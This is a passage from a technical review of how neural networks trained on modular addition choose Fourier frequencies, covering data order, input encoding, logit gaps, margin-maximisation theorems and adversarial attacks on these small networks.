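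The frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues list for networks trained at modulus 118 fit this explanation. Since 118 is 2 × 59, frequency 59 only separates even tokens from odd ones. It appears in five of their eight networks (three MLPs and two transformers). If all 59 frequencies were equally common, we'd expect it in about one of the eight. Eight networks is a small sample, and nobody has yet compared many composite moduli with this question in mind.

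A composite modulus doesn't always produce a preference. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer of neurons that square their input. The networks are trained on every pair, with starting weights that are equally likely to point in any direction. They prove that each neuron is then equally likely to settle on any of the non-constant representations. For an odd modulus, prime or composite, each neuron therefore has the same chance of ending on any frequency. The preference at 66 must depend on something this theorem leaves out, such as the ReLU, the trainable embedding or weight decay.

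### The order of the training examples

Experimenters usually train on the whole training set at once or reshuffle it before each pass. If they instead sort the examples by token number, the numbering affects training.

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, did this with a two-layer transformer at p = 9973, where there are 4,986 frequencies. The network trained on 300,000 pairs, 0.3% of the total, in batches of 256. In the main comparison, four networks had the same starting weights and training pairs and differed only in the order of the examples.

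| Order of examples | Early peak in the embedding | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by a mod 99, then by a; the same every pass | 101, by pass 3 | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| One random order; the same every pass | 2205, by pass 7 | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| New random order every pass | none | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the answer | none | 0.01% after 5,000 passes, which is chance |

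The first order goes through the values a = 0, 99, 198 and so on, then 1, 100, 199 and so on. Frequency 101 matches this pattern because 99 × 101 is 9999, just 26 more than p. A step of 99 tokens is therefore almost exactly one full turn on the circle of frequency 101, so consecutive values in this order lie very close together on it. The starting points of the blocks, 0 to 98, go around the circle once per pass.

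LeDoux trained this version from six seeds, each with its own starting weights and random choice of training pairs. Of the 4,986 available frequencies, 101 became the strongest in the embedding every time, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. This includes the one seed that failed to generalise, where test accuracy stalled at 20% to 25%.

The sorting also influenced which frequencies came next. In the main run, frequency 101 rose above ten times the level of an even spectrum at pass 14. Its double, 202, did so at pass 21, followed by 404 at pass 39 and 808 at pass 61. By the end, 40 frequencies had passed this threshold, and the 14 strongest all belonged to the series that starts at 101 and keeps doubling.

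LeDoux's explanation is that each update changes the weights at which the network computes its next gradient. After an update on batch A with learning rate η, the gradient on batch B is approximately

∇L_B − η H_B ∇L_A,

where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B. The second term depends on which batch came before. If the order changes on every pass, these terms point in varying directions and mostly cancel out over time. If the order stays the same, similar terms recur on every pass and can add up.

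The fixed random order also led to a clear early peak, at frequency 2205, but this is weaker evidence that the order picks the frequency. LeDoux gives the frequencies for only one run with that order, so the starting weights may have helped to select 2205. Even if the order did select it, that would not conflict with the symmetry argument. The order is chosen at random, like the starting weights, and before it is drawn, every frequency has the same chance of coming first.

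These effects are probably much smaller in ordinary experiments. LeDoux deliberately used too little data for the shuffled network to generalise. At p = 97, with 26.5% of the pairs, the shuffled network generalised too, and the network trained in a fixed order was only about 20% faster on the single seed tested. Chughtai and colleagues used the whole training set for every update, so the order of the data could not affect their results.

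### The input encoding

The experimenter can also favour some frequencies through the choice of inputs. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, replace the one-hot vector with an arbitrary list x of p numbers. Each token a is represented by x shifted by a places, wrapping around at the end. Given tokens a and b, the network has to output x shifted by a + b places. If x is a single 1 followed by zeros, this is the usual one-hot set-up.

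Let Xₖ be the size of x's Fourier component at frequency k. If x is a one-hot vector, every Xₖ equals 1. For most other lists, the sizes differ, and Kunin and colleagues derive that the network learns the frequencies in decreasing order of Xₖ.

Kunin and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. It starts from very small weights and trains on all p² pairs with a squared-error loss. While a neuron's weights are small, it hardly affects the output, so the neurons evolve independently. Each one turns towards weights that increase its utility, defined as the correlation between its output and the remaining error, averaged over all pairs. A small neuron turns much faster than it grows, because its turning speed is proportional to its size and its growth rate is proportional to its size squared.

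Every neuron has two lists of input weights and one list of output weights. Let Aₖ, Bₖ and Cₖ be the sizes of their components at frequency k. At the start of training, the utility is

(2/p³) Σₖ Xₖ³ Aₖ Bₖ Cₖ cos δₖ, with k running from 1 to p−1,

where δₖ is zero when the phases of the three components line up correctly with the phase of x. Each frequency contributes a separate term, and the factor Xₖ³ strongly favours the largest components of the encoding. For a neuron of fixed total size, the highest possible utility comes from putting all the weight on the frequency with the largest Xₖ.

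Neurons on the frequency with the largest Xₖ grow fastest and eventually become large enough to affect the output. Kunin and colleagues show that six or more of them together can reproduce this component of the answer perfectly, which lowers the loss by Xₖ²/p. The remaining error has the same form but lacks that frequency, so the process repeats with the next largest Xₖ, and the loss falls in steps, one for each frequency.

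The utility seems to have local maxima at weaker frequencies as well as at the dominant one. Kunin and colleagues state in their proof that it has no others, so that almost every neuron should turn towards the dominant frequency. But if a neuron is entirely on a weaker frequency and a small fraction ε² of its squared size moves to the dominant one, the old term falls by an amount proportional to ε², while the new term adds only an amount proportional to ε³. For small enough ε, the utility goes down, so the weaker frequency is a local maximum and some neurons can settle there from the start. The predicted order can still hold, because neurons on the dominant frequency grow faster and will usually be the first to matter.

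Kunin and colleagues tested the prediction at p = 20 with 18 neurons. Their list x was a sum of three waves, with components of size 10 at frequency 1, 5 at frequency 3 and 2.5 at frequency 5. The network learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5, and the loss curve closely followed the theory. By the formula above, the three steps lower the loss by 5, 1.25 and 0.31.

This experiment alone can't show whether the network learns the strongest wave first or the slowest first, since the strongest wave was also the slowest. Renumbering the tokens separates the two explanations. Multiplication by 3 is a valid renumbering at p = 20, and it turns frequencies 1, 3 and 5 into 3, 9 and 5. A network trained on the renumbered encoding, from renumbered starting weights, would go through the same steps and learn frequency 3, then 9, then 5. That order follows the components' strength but not their speed,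 since 9 is faster than 5.

With one-hot inputs, every term in the utility has the same factor Xₖ³ = 1, whether the modulus is prime or composite. The encoding therefore favours no frequency, and which one a neuron settles on depends on its starting weights.

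## How many frequencies does the task need, and does the choice matter?

A network can answer every pair correctly with a single frequency, and any frequency will work. But the correct answer's logit is then so little above the next-highest that the network needs very large weights to reach a low loss. Adding frequencies increases this margin, and some sets increase it much more than others.

### One frequency

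Frequency k gives the right answer a logit of 1 and an answer that is off by d a logit of cos(2πkd/p). As d runs from 1 to p−1, the remainder of kd modulo p takes every value from 1 to p−1 exactly once. So for every frequency, some wrong answer is one step away from the right one on the circle, and the logit gap between them is 1 − cos(2π/p). At p = 113 this gap is about 0.0015, and doubling p cuts it to roughly a quarter. The frequency only determines which wrong answer comes second. For k = 14, that answer is off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than 113.

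In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a single-frequency network at p = 67. They supplied the cosine and sine of each token's angle and trained only the remaining weights. Five ReLU neurons were enough for perfect accuracy. The trained neurons had roughly equal weights and evenly spaced phases, and each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase.

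Pearce and colleagues also prove that this arrangement always ranks the right answer first if the neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Each neuron then contributes three terms to the score of answer c. Two of them depend on the neuron's phase and cancel when five or more evenly spaced neurons add up. Up to a constant, what remains is

cos²(πk(a−b)/p) · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The first factor is never zero when p is odd, so the right answer always scores highest. But at p = 67 the factor falls to 0.00055 when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, which shrinks the gap for those pairs from 0.0044 to 0.0000024.

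Ordinary training rarely produces single-frequency networks. McCracken and colleagues found them only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched. Their average logit gap was about 2.8, and the average was larger in networks that had learned more frequencies.

A network that uses a single frequency needs large weights to produce the gap. The main transformer of Nanda and colleagues has a test loss of about 0.00000024, which requires a gap of around 16. At p = 113, one plain cosine would need an amplitude of about 10,000 to produce that gap, while equal cosines at the transformer's five key frequencies would need amplitudes of about 7 each, or 33 in total. Pearce and colleagues similarly explain that their fully trained network used several frequencies (4, 5, 7 and 26) because constructive interference lowers the loss without larger weights, which weight decay would penalise.

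### How a second frequency helps

A second frequency helps if the near-misses of the first, meaning the wrong answers close to the right one on its circle, are far away on the second circle. In the earlier example from Nanda and colleagues, frequency 35 gives a score close to −1 to the answer that is off by 8, the runner-up on frequency 14. But the answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 on frequency 14 and 0.961 on frequency 35, so it becomes the new runner-up. Frequency 52 then pushes that answer down, with a score of −0.65. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, but 52 × 16 leaves a remainder of 41 modulo 113, and the cosine of 41/113 of a turn is −0.65.)

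The table follows this example up to the full set of frequencies, giving each cosine an amplitude of 1.

| Frequencies at p = 113 | Smallest gap | Runner-up is off by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0015 | 8 |
| 14, 35 | 0.045 | 16 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 0.53 | 48 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 | 16 |
| all 56 | 56.5 | all wrong answers tie |

Adding a second frequency multiplies the gap by about 29, and adding a third multiplies it by about 12. These factors are far larger than the increase in total amplitude, so most of the improvement comes from how the waves combine.

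The same calculation helps explain why the transformer that uses only 40, 44 and 53 needs 2.3 times the main network's total amplitude to reach nearly the same test loss. With equal amplitudes, its three frequencies have a smallest gap of 0.55, or 0.18 per unit of total amplitude, compared with 0.48 per unit for the main network's five. The three-frequency network should therefore need about 2.6 times the total amplitude for the same gap, which is close to the actual 2.3, although its real amplitudes are uneven.

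### A worked example at p = 23

At p = 23 there are only 11 frequencies, few enough to compare every pair. The columns below give the scores of five wrong answers, again with an amplitude of 1 for each cosine. The right answer scores 1 with one frequency and 2 with a pair.

| Frequencies | Off by 1 | Off by 4 | Off by 5 | Off by 9 | Off by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.963 | 0.460 | 0.203 | −0.776 | −0.991 |
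| 2 | 0.854 | −0.577 | −0.917 | 0.203 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.683 | 0.854 | 0.963 | −0.776 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.817 | −0.117 | −0.714 | −0.572 | −0.028 |
| 1 and 5 | 1.166 | 1.143 | 1.058 | 0.187 | −1.766 |

Frequencies 1, 2 and 5 each have a nearest competitor at 0.963, so none is better than another on its own, but the pairs differ greatly. An answer that is off by 1 is one step away on the circle of frequency 1 and only two steps away on that of frequency 2. It scores highly on both, so the pair {1, 2} has a gap of just 0.183. On the circle of frequency 5, the same answer is five steps away, almost a quarter of a turn, and scores only 0.203. The pair {1, 5} therefore has a gap of 0.834, and three wrong answers have scores almost equally close to that of the right one.

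Renumbering the tokens doesn't change the gap, so the 55 frequency pairs at p = 23 fall into five families of 11, and all the pairs in a family have the same gap. The next table gives one pair from each family, along with some larger sets. Larger sets also have more total amplitude, so the last column divides the gap by the number of frequencies.

| Frequencies at p = 23 | Smallest gap | Runner-up is off by | Gap per frequency |
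|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1, 2 | 0.183 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1, 3 | 0.355 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1, 7 | 0.463 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 1, 4 | 0.577 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1, 5 | 0.834 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1, 5, 8 | 1.931 | 3 | 0.64 |
| all eleven | 11.5 | all tie | 1.05 |

The best pair has more than four times the gap of the worst, and a larger gap than the three frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Those three are the worst triple at p = 23, and 1, 5 and 8 are the best. No smaller set has as large a gap as all eleven frequencies, even after dividing by the number of frequencies, which is consistent with the theorem of Morwani and colleagues about the largest possible margin. Leaving out one frequency reduces the gap only a little. Any ten have a gap of 9.5, or 0.95 per frequency.

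The worst family of pairs has frequencies in the ratio 1 to 2, which McCracken and colleagues found less often than expected in their MLPs at modulus 91. The published transformers don't clearly show the same shortfall. The 20 lists of frequencies at p = 113 from Nanda and colleagues and from Chughtai and colleagues contain 109 pairs, two of which have the ratio 1 to 2. Random choice would give about four, so the difference could easily be chance.

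### How many random frequencies are enough?

Checking every set is impractical at large moduli, but McCracken and colleagues estimate how well a random set will do. They write n for the modulus and draw m frequencies independently and uniformly. Each one contributes a cosine of amplitude 1, so the right answer scores m. Their Theorem 4.7 states that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than δm if

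m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Here δ is the required gap as a fraction of the right answer's score. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus:

| Required gap | n = 113, ρ = 0.5 | n = 113, ρ = 0.9 | n = 4,999, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| δ = 0.5 | 12 | 16 | 21 |

The proof represents a choice of m frequencies as a point v in an m-dimensional cube. The coordinates of v are the frequencies divided by n, so each is between 0 and 1. For a wrong answer that is off by d, the coordinates of dv are the number of turns between that answer and the right one on each circle. Whole turns make no difference, so the wrong answer is hard to distinguish from the right one if dv is close to a point with whole-number coordinates.

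McCracken and colleagues approximate 1 − cos x by x²/2. The gap for that wrong answer is then about 2π² times the squared distance from dv to the nearest whole-number point, so it exceeds δm if that distance is more than r = √(δm/(2π²)).

For each d, the points v that fail this test lie in dᵐ small balls of radius r/d. Their total volume is the same for every d, because there are dᵐ times as many balls as for d = 1 and each has 1/dᵐ of the volume. Only the values of d up to n/2 matter, since answers that are off by d and by −d have the same score. Adding up the volumes gives an upper estimate of the probability that a random set fails. After an approximation for the volume of a ball in m dimensions, the estimate becomes

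(n/2) · (eδ/π)^(m/2).

Requiring this to be less than 1 − ρ gives the theorem. The logarithm appears because the estimate grows in proportion to n, as a larger modulus adds more wrong answers, while each extra frequency multiplies the estimate by a fixed factor, about 0.29 for δ = 0.1 and 0.66 for δ = 0.5.

McCracken and colleagues call the result a theorem, but the argument is partly heuristic. Replacing 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is larger for every nonzero x, overstates the gap. The approximation is accurate only when the wrong answer is close to the correct one on every circle, as they expect the runner-up to be. Adding up the volumes of the balls errs in the opposite direction, because it counts overlaps more than once.

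In small cases, the guaranteed gap is generally smaller than the actual gap. At p = 23 and ρ = 0.5, the formula guarantees a gap of 0.43 for three frequencies, but the median gap over all triples of distinct frequencies is 1.26 and the smallest is 0.50. For five frequencies at p = 113, it guarantees 0.87, while the main transformer's set has a gap of 2.41 at equal amplitudes.

The theorem assumes that the frequencies have equal amplitudes, which is only roughly true of trained networks. It also assumes that the frequencies are chosen at random, which is more realistic, given how the set of frequencies varies between seeds.

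If δ is π/e³, about 0.156, and ρ is 0.5, the condition simplifies to m > ln n. For n = 89 and 91 this gives 4.5, the average number of frequencies that McCracken and colleagues observed. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because other values of δ and ρ would give quite different numbers, and McCracken and colleagues say it isn't clear which values describe the networks best. The logarithmic growth is a better test, because it doesn't depend on these values.

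Theorem 4.7 gives a number of frequencies that is enough, and a counting argument shows that the logarithm in it is unavoidable. Any set that reaches δ = 0.5, however it is chosen, must have at least ln p / ln 6 frequencies. If we divide each of the m circles into six equal arcs, an answer's position on all the circles puts it in one of 6ᵐ boxes. When there are more answers than boxes, two answers share a box and are less than a sixth of a turn apart on every circle. A wrong answer that differs from the right one by the distance between these two then scores more than 0.5 on every frequency, so the gap is below m/2 and the set falls short of δ = 0.5. At p = 113, two frequencies give only 36 boxes, so no pair can reach δ = 0.5.

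With five frequencies at n = 113 and δ = 0.156, the guaranteed gap is 0.78, so a wrong answer could still have 46% of the right answer's probability. To get a low loss, the network also has to scale up its weights, but by far less than with one frequency.

### Fewer frequencies in a one-layer network

He et al. measured how the number of frequencies affects the loss of networks that they constructed directly instead of training. The networks have one-hot inputs and one hidden layer. Each neuron has a single frequency, all neurons have the same weight scale, and the phases of each frequency's neurons are spread evenly around the circle. For each number of frequencies, they averaged the loss over every possible set of that many frequencies.

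| Number of frequencies | Average loss | Standard deviation across sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 | 0.0000001 |
| all | 0.000000000000007 | – |

The loss varies between pairs of frequencies but barely between single frequencies. For sets of eight frequencies, the standard deviation of the loss is more than three times its average, so a few bad sets must account for most of that average.

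The reported losses suggest that this comparison did not keep the number of neurons fixed at 128, although He and colleagues describe it that way. For neurons that square their input, a frequency's contribution is Pearce and colleagues' expression above, multiplied by the number of neurons on that frequency. At p = 23, the modulus in He and colleagues' other experiments, 128 neurons on one frequency should give a loss of about 0.55. The reported loss is 1.64, which matches the expression for 11.6 neurons, one eleventh of the total.

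He et al. therefore probably removed a frequency's neurons along with the frequency, instead of reassigning them. If so, part of the fall in loss comes from having more neurons. Using all frequencies still has a large advantage when the number of neurons is fixed. With 128 squaring neurons at p = 23, the smallest gap over all inputs is about 0.02 if the neurons share one frequency and about 33 if they are divided evenly among all eleven.

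The choice of pair matters in these networks too. With 11.6 neurons per frequency, the expression gives an average loss of about 0.52 for {1, 5} and 0.76 for {1, 2}. However, with one neuron's worth of signal on each frequency, the worst-case gap is only 0.012 for {1, 5}, compared with 0.018 for {1, 2}. The gap for {1, 5} is smaller because the factor that depends on a−b is small for both frequencies when a and b differ by 11. Which pair is better therefore depends on whether we judge a network by its average loss or by its hardest input.

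That factor also limits how far the right answer can lead when the network uses the full set of frequencies. He et al. show that when every frequency has the same number of squaring neurons with balanced phases, the scores peak at a+b, with peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For a = 3 and b = 5 at p = 23, the right answer is 8 and the smaller peaks are at 6 and 10. If each frequency contributes one neuron's worth of signal, the right answer leads these two by p/8, or about 2.9, compared with 11.5 for plain cosines.

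Using every frequency is not enough if the phases are badly distributed. When He and colleagues kept all the frequencies but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss rose to 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 from guessing evenly among the 23 answers.

### Frequencies and adversarial attacks

The choice of frequencies also affects which small changes to the input can make a network fail. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) studies these adversarial attacks on modular addition networks. It splits each change to the embedding into a part that shifts tokens around their circles and a part that resizes the circles. A shift moves the peak of a frequency's cosine towards a wrong answer, while shrinking a circle weakens that frequency's contribution to the gap. Neither has much effect at a frequency that the rest of the network doesn't use.

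The study's standard attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input to raise the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. The successful changes were concentrated at the frequencies the network used. Attacks restricted to those frequencies were competitive with the standard attack, which had full access to the network's gradients.

The overlap between two networks' frequencies also predicted how well an attack on one would work on the other. Two networks can therefore be perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs and still have different weaknesses. If each network has four of the 56 frequencies at p = 113, chosen at random, about three quarters of pairs have no frequency in common, so attacks should usually transfer poorly between seeds.

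By the same reasoning, *Attacking the Representation Manifold* predicts that adversarial training, in which the network also trains on attacked inputs, makes networks more robust by broadening the range of frequencies they use. This fits the gap calculations, since a larger set of frequencies usually has a wider gap, and an attack must then disturb more circles to close it. The extra frequencies take up some of the network's limited capacity, and the paper links the change to a trade-off between capacity and robustness.

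## Why does theory predict that every frequency is used?

For a given total amplitude, equal cosines at all the frequencies give the right answer a larger lead than any other combination. If training favours large leads, it should therefore produce networks that use every frequency. Morwani and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea for one-layer networks with one-hot inputs. The theorem describes the best possible network, which training may not find.

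### Why a small penalty favours a large margin

A network can widen all its logit gaps by enlarging its weights, so gaps are only comparable between networks whose weights have the same norm. The margin is the smallest gap over the whole data set after rescaling the weights to a fixed norm. If the neurons square their input, doubling every weight multiplies every logit by eight, with a factor of four from the input weights and two from the output weights. A network whose logits grow as a fixed power of its weights is homogeneous, and that power is its degree. The degree is 3 for squaring neurons and 2 for ReLU neurons without biases.

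In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied homogeneous networks that minimise the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. They proved that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of these networks approaches the largest possible for any network of the same design.

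To see why, suppose the weights have total size R, and the margin at size 1 is γ. With degree 3, the smallest gap is R³γ, so the quantity to minimise is roughly

exp(−R³γ) + λRʳ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and r is a fixed power. The penalty depends only on R. If two networks have the same R, the one with the larger margin has the lower total.

The penalty has to be weak because the smallest gap dominates the loss only when the weights are large. In this approximation, a pair with a gap of 1 adds 2.7 times as much to the loss as a pair with a gap of 2. If larger weights make both gaps ten times as large, the first pair adds about 22,000 times as much as the second.

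### What the theorem states

In the network of Morwani and colleagues, answer c receives the score

Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ(c),

where i runs over the neurons. The lists uᵢ and vᵢ hold the weights that neuron i attaches to the first and second token, and wᵢ holds its output weights.

They measure the size of the network by the L2,3 norm. For each neuron, we take the ordinary length of the list of all its 3p weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. We then cube these lengths, add them up over the neurons and take the cube root:

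‖θ‖₂,₃ = (Σᵢ ‖(uᵢ, vᵢ, wᵢ)‖³)^(1/3).

An ordinary L2 penalty adds up the squared lengths instead, which penalizes splitting a neuron into smaller ones. For example, suppose we replace a neuron of length 1 with eight copies of length ½. Each copy produces an eighth of the output, so the network computes the same function. The sum of cubes is still 1, but the sum of squares has doubled. Because the L2,3 norm doesn't change when a neuron is split this way, the proof can spread weight over as many neurons as necessary.

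Theorem 7 of Morwani and colleagues covers networks of this form with at least 4(p−1) neurons, where p is an odd prime. Over all p² input pairs, the largest margin at an L2,3 norm of 1 is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p−1)).

Every network that reaches this margin has two properties:

- Each neuron has a single frequency k. Its weights are u(a) = λ cos(θᵤ + 2πka/p), v(b) = λ cos(θᵥ + 2πkb/p) and w(c) = λ cos(θ_w + 2πkc/p), with the same λ in all three and θᵤ + θᵥ = θ_w.
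- Each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

At p = 71, the theorem requires 280 neurons and gives a margin of about 0.00046. The formula for the margin doesn't include the number of neurons, so a wider network can't achieve a larger margin.

### Why each neuron has one frequency

The margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer, which makes it hard to divide among neurons. Morwani and colleagues therefore start with an average gap. For each input pair, they subtract the mean score of the wrong answers from the score of the right one, then average the result over all pairs. This average is never smaller than the margin, and each neuron contributes to it separately.

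Squaring u(a) + v(b) produces u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). The two squares drop out of the average. For example, u(a)² doesn't change with b, while the right answer runs through every possible value as b varies, so this term raises right and wrong answers equally. The product 2u(a)v(b) leaves

4/((p−1)p²) · Σₖ |û(k)| |v̂(k)| |ŵ(k)| cos(θᵤ(k) + θᵥ(k) − θ_w(k)), with k running from 1 to (p−1)/2.

Here û(k), v̂(k) and ŵ(k) are the Fourier components of the neuron's three lists of weights, and the θs are their phases. Changing a phase doesn't change the size of the weights, so the best neuron has θᵤ + θᵥ = θ_w, which makes the cosine equal to 1.

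Each term is a product of three sizes, while the norm limits the sum of their squares. For a fixed sum of squares, the product is largest when all three sizes are equal. A frequency with a share s of the neuron's squared weight then contributes in proportion to s^(3/2). Splitting the squared weight evenly between two frequencies gives 2 × 0.354, or 71% of what a single frequency gives. Splitting it evenly over all 35 frequencies at p = 71 gives only 17%. A neuron's total contribution is therefore largest when all its weight is on one frequency.

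Kunin and colleagues' formula for utility contains the same sum of triple products. They use it to follow a small neuron during training, while Morwani and colleagues use it only to find the best neuron.

### Why the network has every frequency

A network could reach the largest average gap with all its neurons on the same frequency, but its margin would be tiny because some gaps would be far below the average.

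Suppose frequency k contributes a cosine of amplitude aₖ to the logits. The gap to a wrong answer that is off by d is then

gap(d) = Σₖ aₖ (1 − cos(2πkd/p)).

For any frequency k, the values of cos(2πkd/p) for d = 0 to p−1 add up to zero. The value at d = 0 is 1, so the others add up to −1, and the average of 1 − cos(2πkd/p) over d = 1 to p−1 is p/(p−1). The average gap is therefore p/(p−1) times the total amplitude, however the amplitude is divided among the frequencies.

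The smallest gap can equal the average only if all the gaps are equal. The sum Σₖ aₖ cos(2πkd/p) must then have the same value for every nonzero d. A list of p numbers in which all but one are equal contains every frequency in equal amounts, so all the aₖ must be equal.

We can check this at p = 7 with a total amplitude of 3:

| Amplitudes at k = 1, 2, 3 | Gap, off by 1 | Gap, off by 2 | Gap, off by 3 | Average gap |
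|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1.13 | 3.67 | 5.70 | 3.50 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 2.40 | 4.69 | 3.42 | 3.50 |
| 1.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.26 | 3.52 | 3.72 | 3.50 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

To complete the proof, Morwani and colleagues build a network that produces these equal cosines. The expression cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) expands into four products, each with one factor that depends on a, one on b and one on c. Two squaring neurons can produce each product, because (x+y)² − (x−y)² = 4xy. That makes eight neurons per frequency, or 4(p−1) in total, which is where the width condition comes from. With amplitude 1 at every frequency, the right answer scores (p−1)/2 and each wrong answer scores −1/2. (Morwani and colleagues print 0 for the wrong answers, but the proof only needs them to tie.)

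The condition on the width is sufficient but not necessary. Six neurons per frequency can also produce the cosine exactly, for instance if their input phases advance in steps of 60° for one token and 240° for the other. The theorem's conclusions therefore also hold with 3(p−1) neurons.

This derivation assumes that the logits are sums of plain cosines, but Morwani and colleagues also cover networks whose logits contain other terms. In any network with the largest margin, the right answer's logit must exceed every wrong answer's logit by the same amount on every input pair. Logits with this constant gap contain all frequencies equally, and each neuron can contribute only its own frequency. The cubed lengths of the neurons at each frequency must therefore add up to the same total. The number of neurons can still vary between frequencies, since a few long neurons can match the total of many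 short ones.

### Networks trained at p = 71

Morwani and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with 500 neurons, trained by gradient descent for 40,000 steps. They doubled the learning rate ten times during training, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the gaps widen. One network had squaring neurons and an L2,3 penalty, as in the theorem. The other had ReLU neurons and an ordinary L2 penalty. Both penalties had a strength of 0.0001.

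| | Squaring neurons, L2,3 penalty | ReLU neurons, L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a neuron's input power at its strongest frequency | almost exactly 1 | about 0.9 |
| Neurons per frequency | close to uniform over all 35 | close to uniform over all 35 |

The squaring network's margin also approached the theoretical maximum. This alone is weak evidence that every frequency was present, because equal cosines at any 34 of the 35 frequencies already give 97% of that maximum. The direct count of neurons at each frequency is stronger evidence.

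The theorem doesn't cover the ReLU network, but the network's penalty matches its degree in the same way. The network has degree 2, so four copies of a neuron with halved weights together produce the same output as the original and have the same sum of squared weights. The theorem doesn't give the shape of the best ReLU neuron, and the trained neurons keep about a tenth of their power at frequencies other than their main one.

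Much of that remainder may be unnecessary for the task. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained one-layer ReLU networks at p = 113 on half the pairs and replaced some of the training answers with random wrong ones. They then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. Even with 80% of the training answers wrong, the filtered networks were nearly perfect on the test pairs. Filtering also improved test accuracy when all the training answers were correct. The remaining phases approximately satisfied θᵤ + θᵥ = θ_w, and replacing ReLU with squaring after training preserved or improved test accuracy. The ReLU weights therefore seem close to the theorem's solution, with an extra part that often memorises wrong answers.

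He et al. found the same even spread of single-frequency neurons in a more general task, where each token is a tuple of numbers and each position in the tuple has its own modulus.

### Gromov's explicit weights

Before the theorem, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gave a solution that uses every frequency, with cosine weights for a one-layer network of squaring neurons. Each neuron has one frequency and two random input phases, and its output phase is their sum.

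When such a neuron squares its input and multiplies the result by its output weights, it produces several waves. One of them is cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), whose phase is zero in every neuron. If N neurons cover the frequencies evenly, waves of this form add up to an amount proportional to N at the right answer and cancel at the wrong ones. The other waves have random phases, so their sum typically grows only like √N. A wide enough network therefore gives the right answer for every pair. The extra neurons repeat existing frequencies with different phases, which improves the cancellation.

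Morwani and colleagues construct a special case, choosing the phases so that the unwanted waves cancel exactly instead of approximately with eight neurons per frequency. Gromov's trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than his random-phase weights did, because training can adjust the phases.

Gromov's networks learned periodic weights at all the frequencies under plain gradient descent, with a squared-error loss and no penalty on the weights. The sum of a neuron's two input phases was usually close to its output phase, though the weights were somewhat noisy. The theorem of Wei and colleagues doesn't explain this result because it requires a cross-entropy loss and a penalty. Squared error gives a more direct reason to use every frequency. The target, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all the others, contains every frequency equally, so a network that lacks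 one can't bring the loss to zero.

Gromov reported that the same weights also work with ReLU, given more neurons, but had no proof. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves this for odd primes. If the two input phases are random and independent, the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof works for any non-zero frequencies, even if all the neurons use the same one.

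### Adding more than two numbers

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* extends the theorem to sums of s numbers. The neurons raise their input to the power s instead of squaring it, and the norm becomes L2,s+1 to match the new degree. Given at least 2^(2s−2) (p−1) neurons, the largest margin is

γ* = 2 s! / ((2s+2)^((s+1)/2) (p−1) p^((s−1)/2)),

which reduces to the earlier formula for s = 2. Both conclusions carry over: each neuron has one frequency, and the network has all of them.

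The required width grows quickly because the cosine of a longer sum expands into more products. For each frequency, a sum of s numbers gives 2ˢ products, and each product takes 2^(s−1) neurons. At p = 47, the network needs 184 neurons for two numbers, 736 for three, 2,944 for four and 11,776 for five. The four-number network in which all 23 frequencies appeared had exactly 2,944 neurons. It trained on only half of the possible inputs, so the full data set isn't always necessary in practice.

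Gromov's random phases also work for sums of more than two numbers. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives the weights and tests them at p = 23, where the required width again grows exponentially with the number of terms. Networks trained to add four numbers modulo 11 learned similar periodic weights.

### Does training reach the largest margin?

The theorem of Wei and colleagues describes the global optimum, but training may stop elsewhere. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) summarises known results showing that gradient descent with very small steps leads homogeneous networks to a KKT point of the margin problem, where the weights satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a maximum. Points other than the global maximum can also satisfy these conditions.

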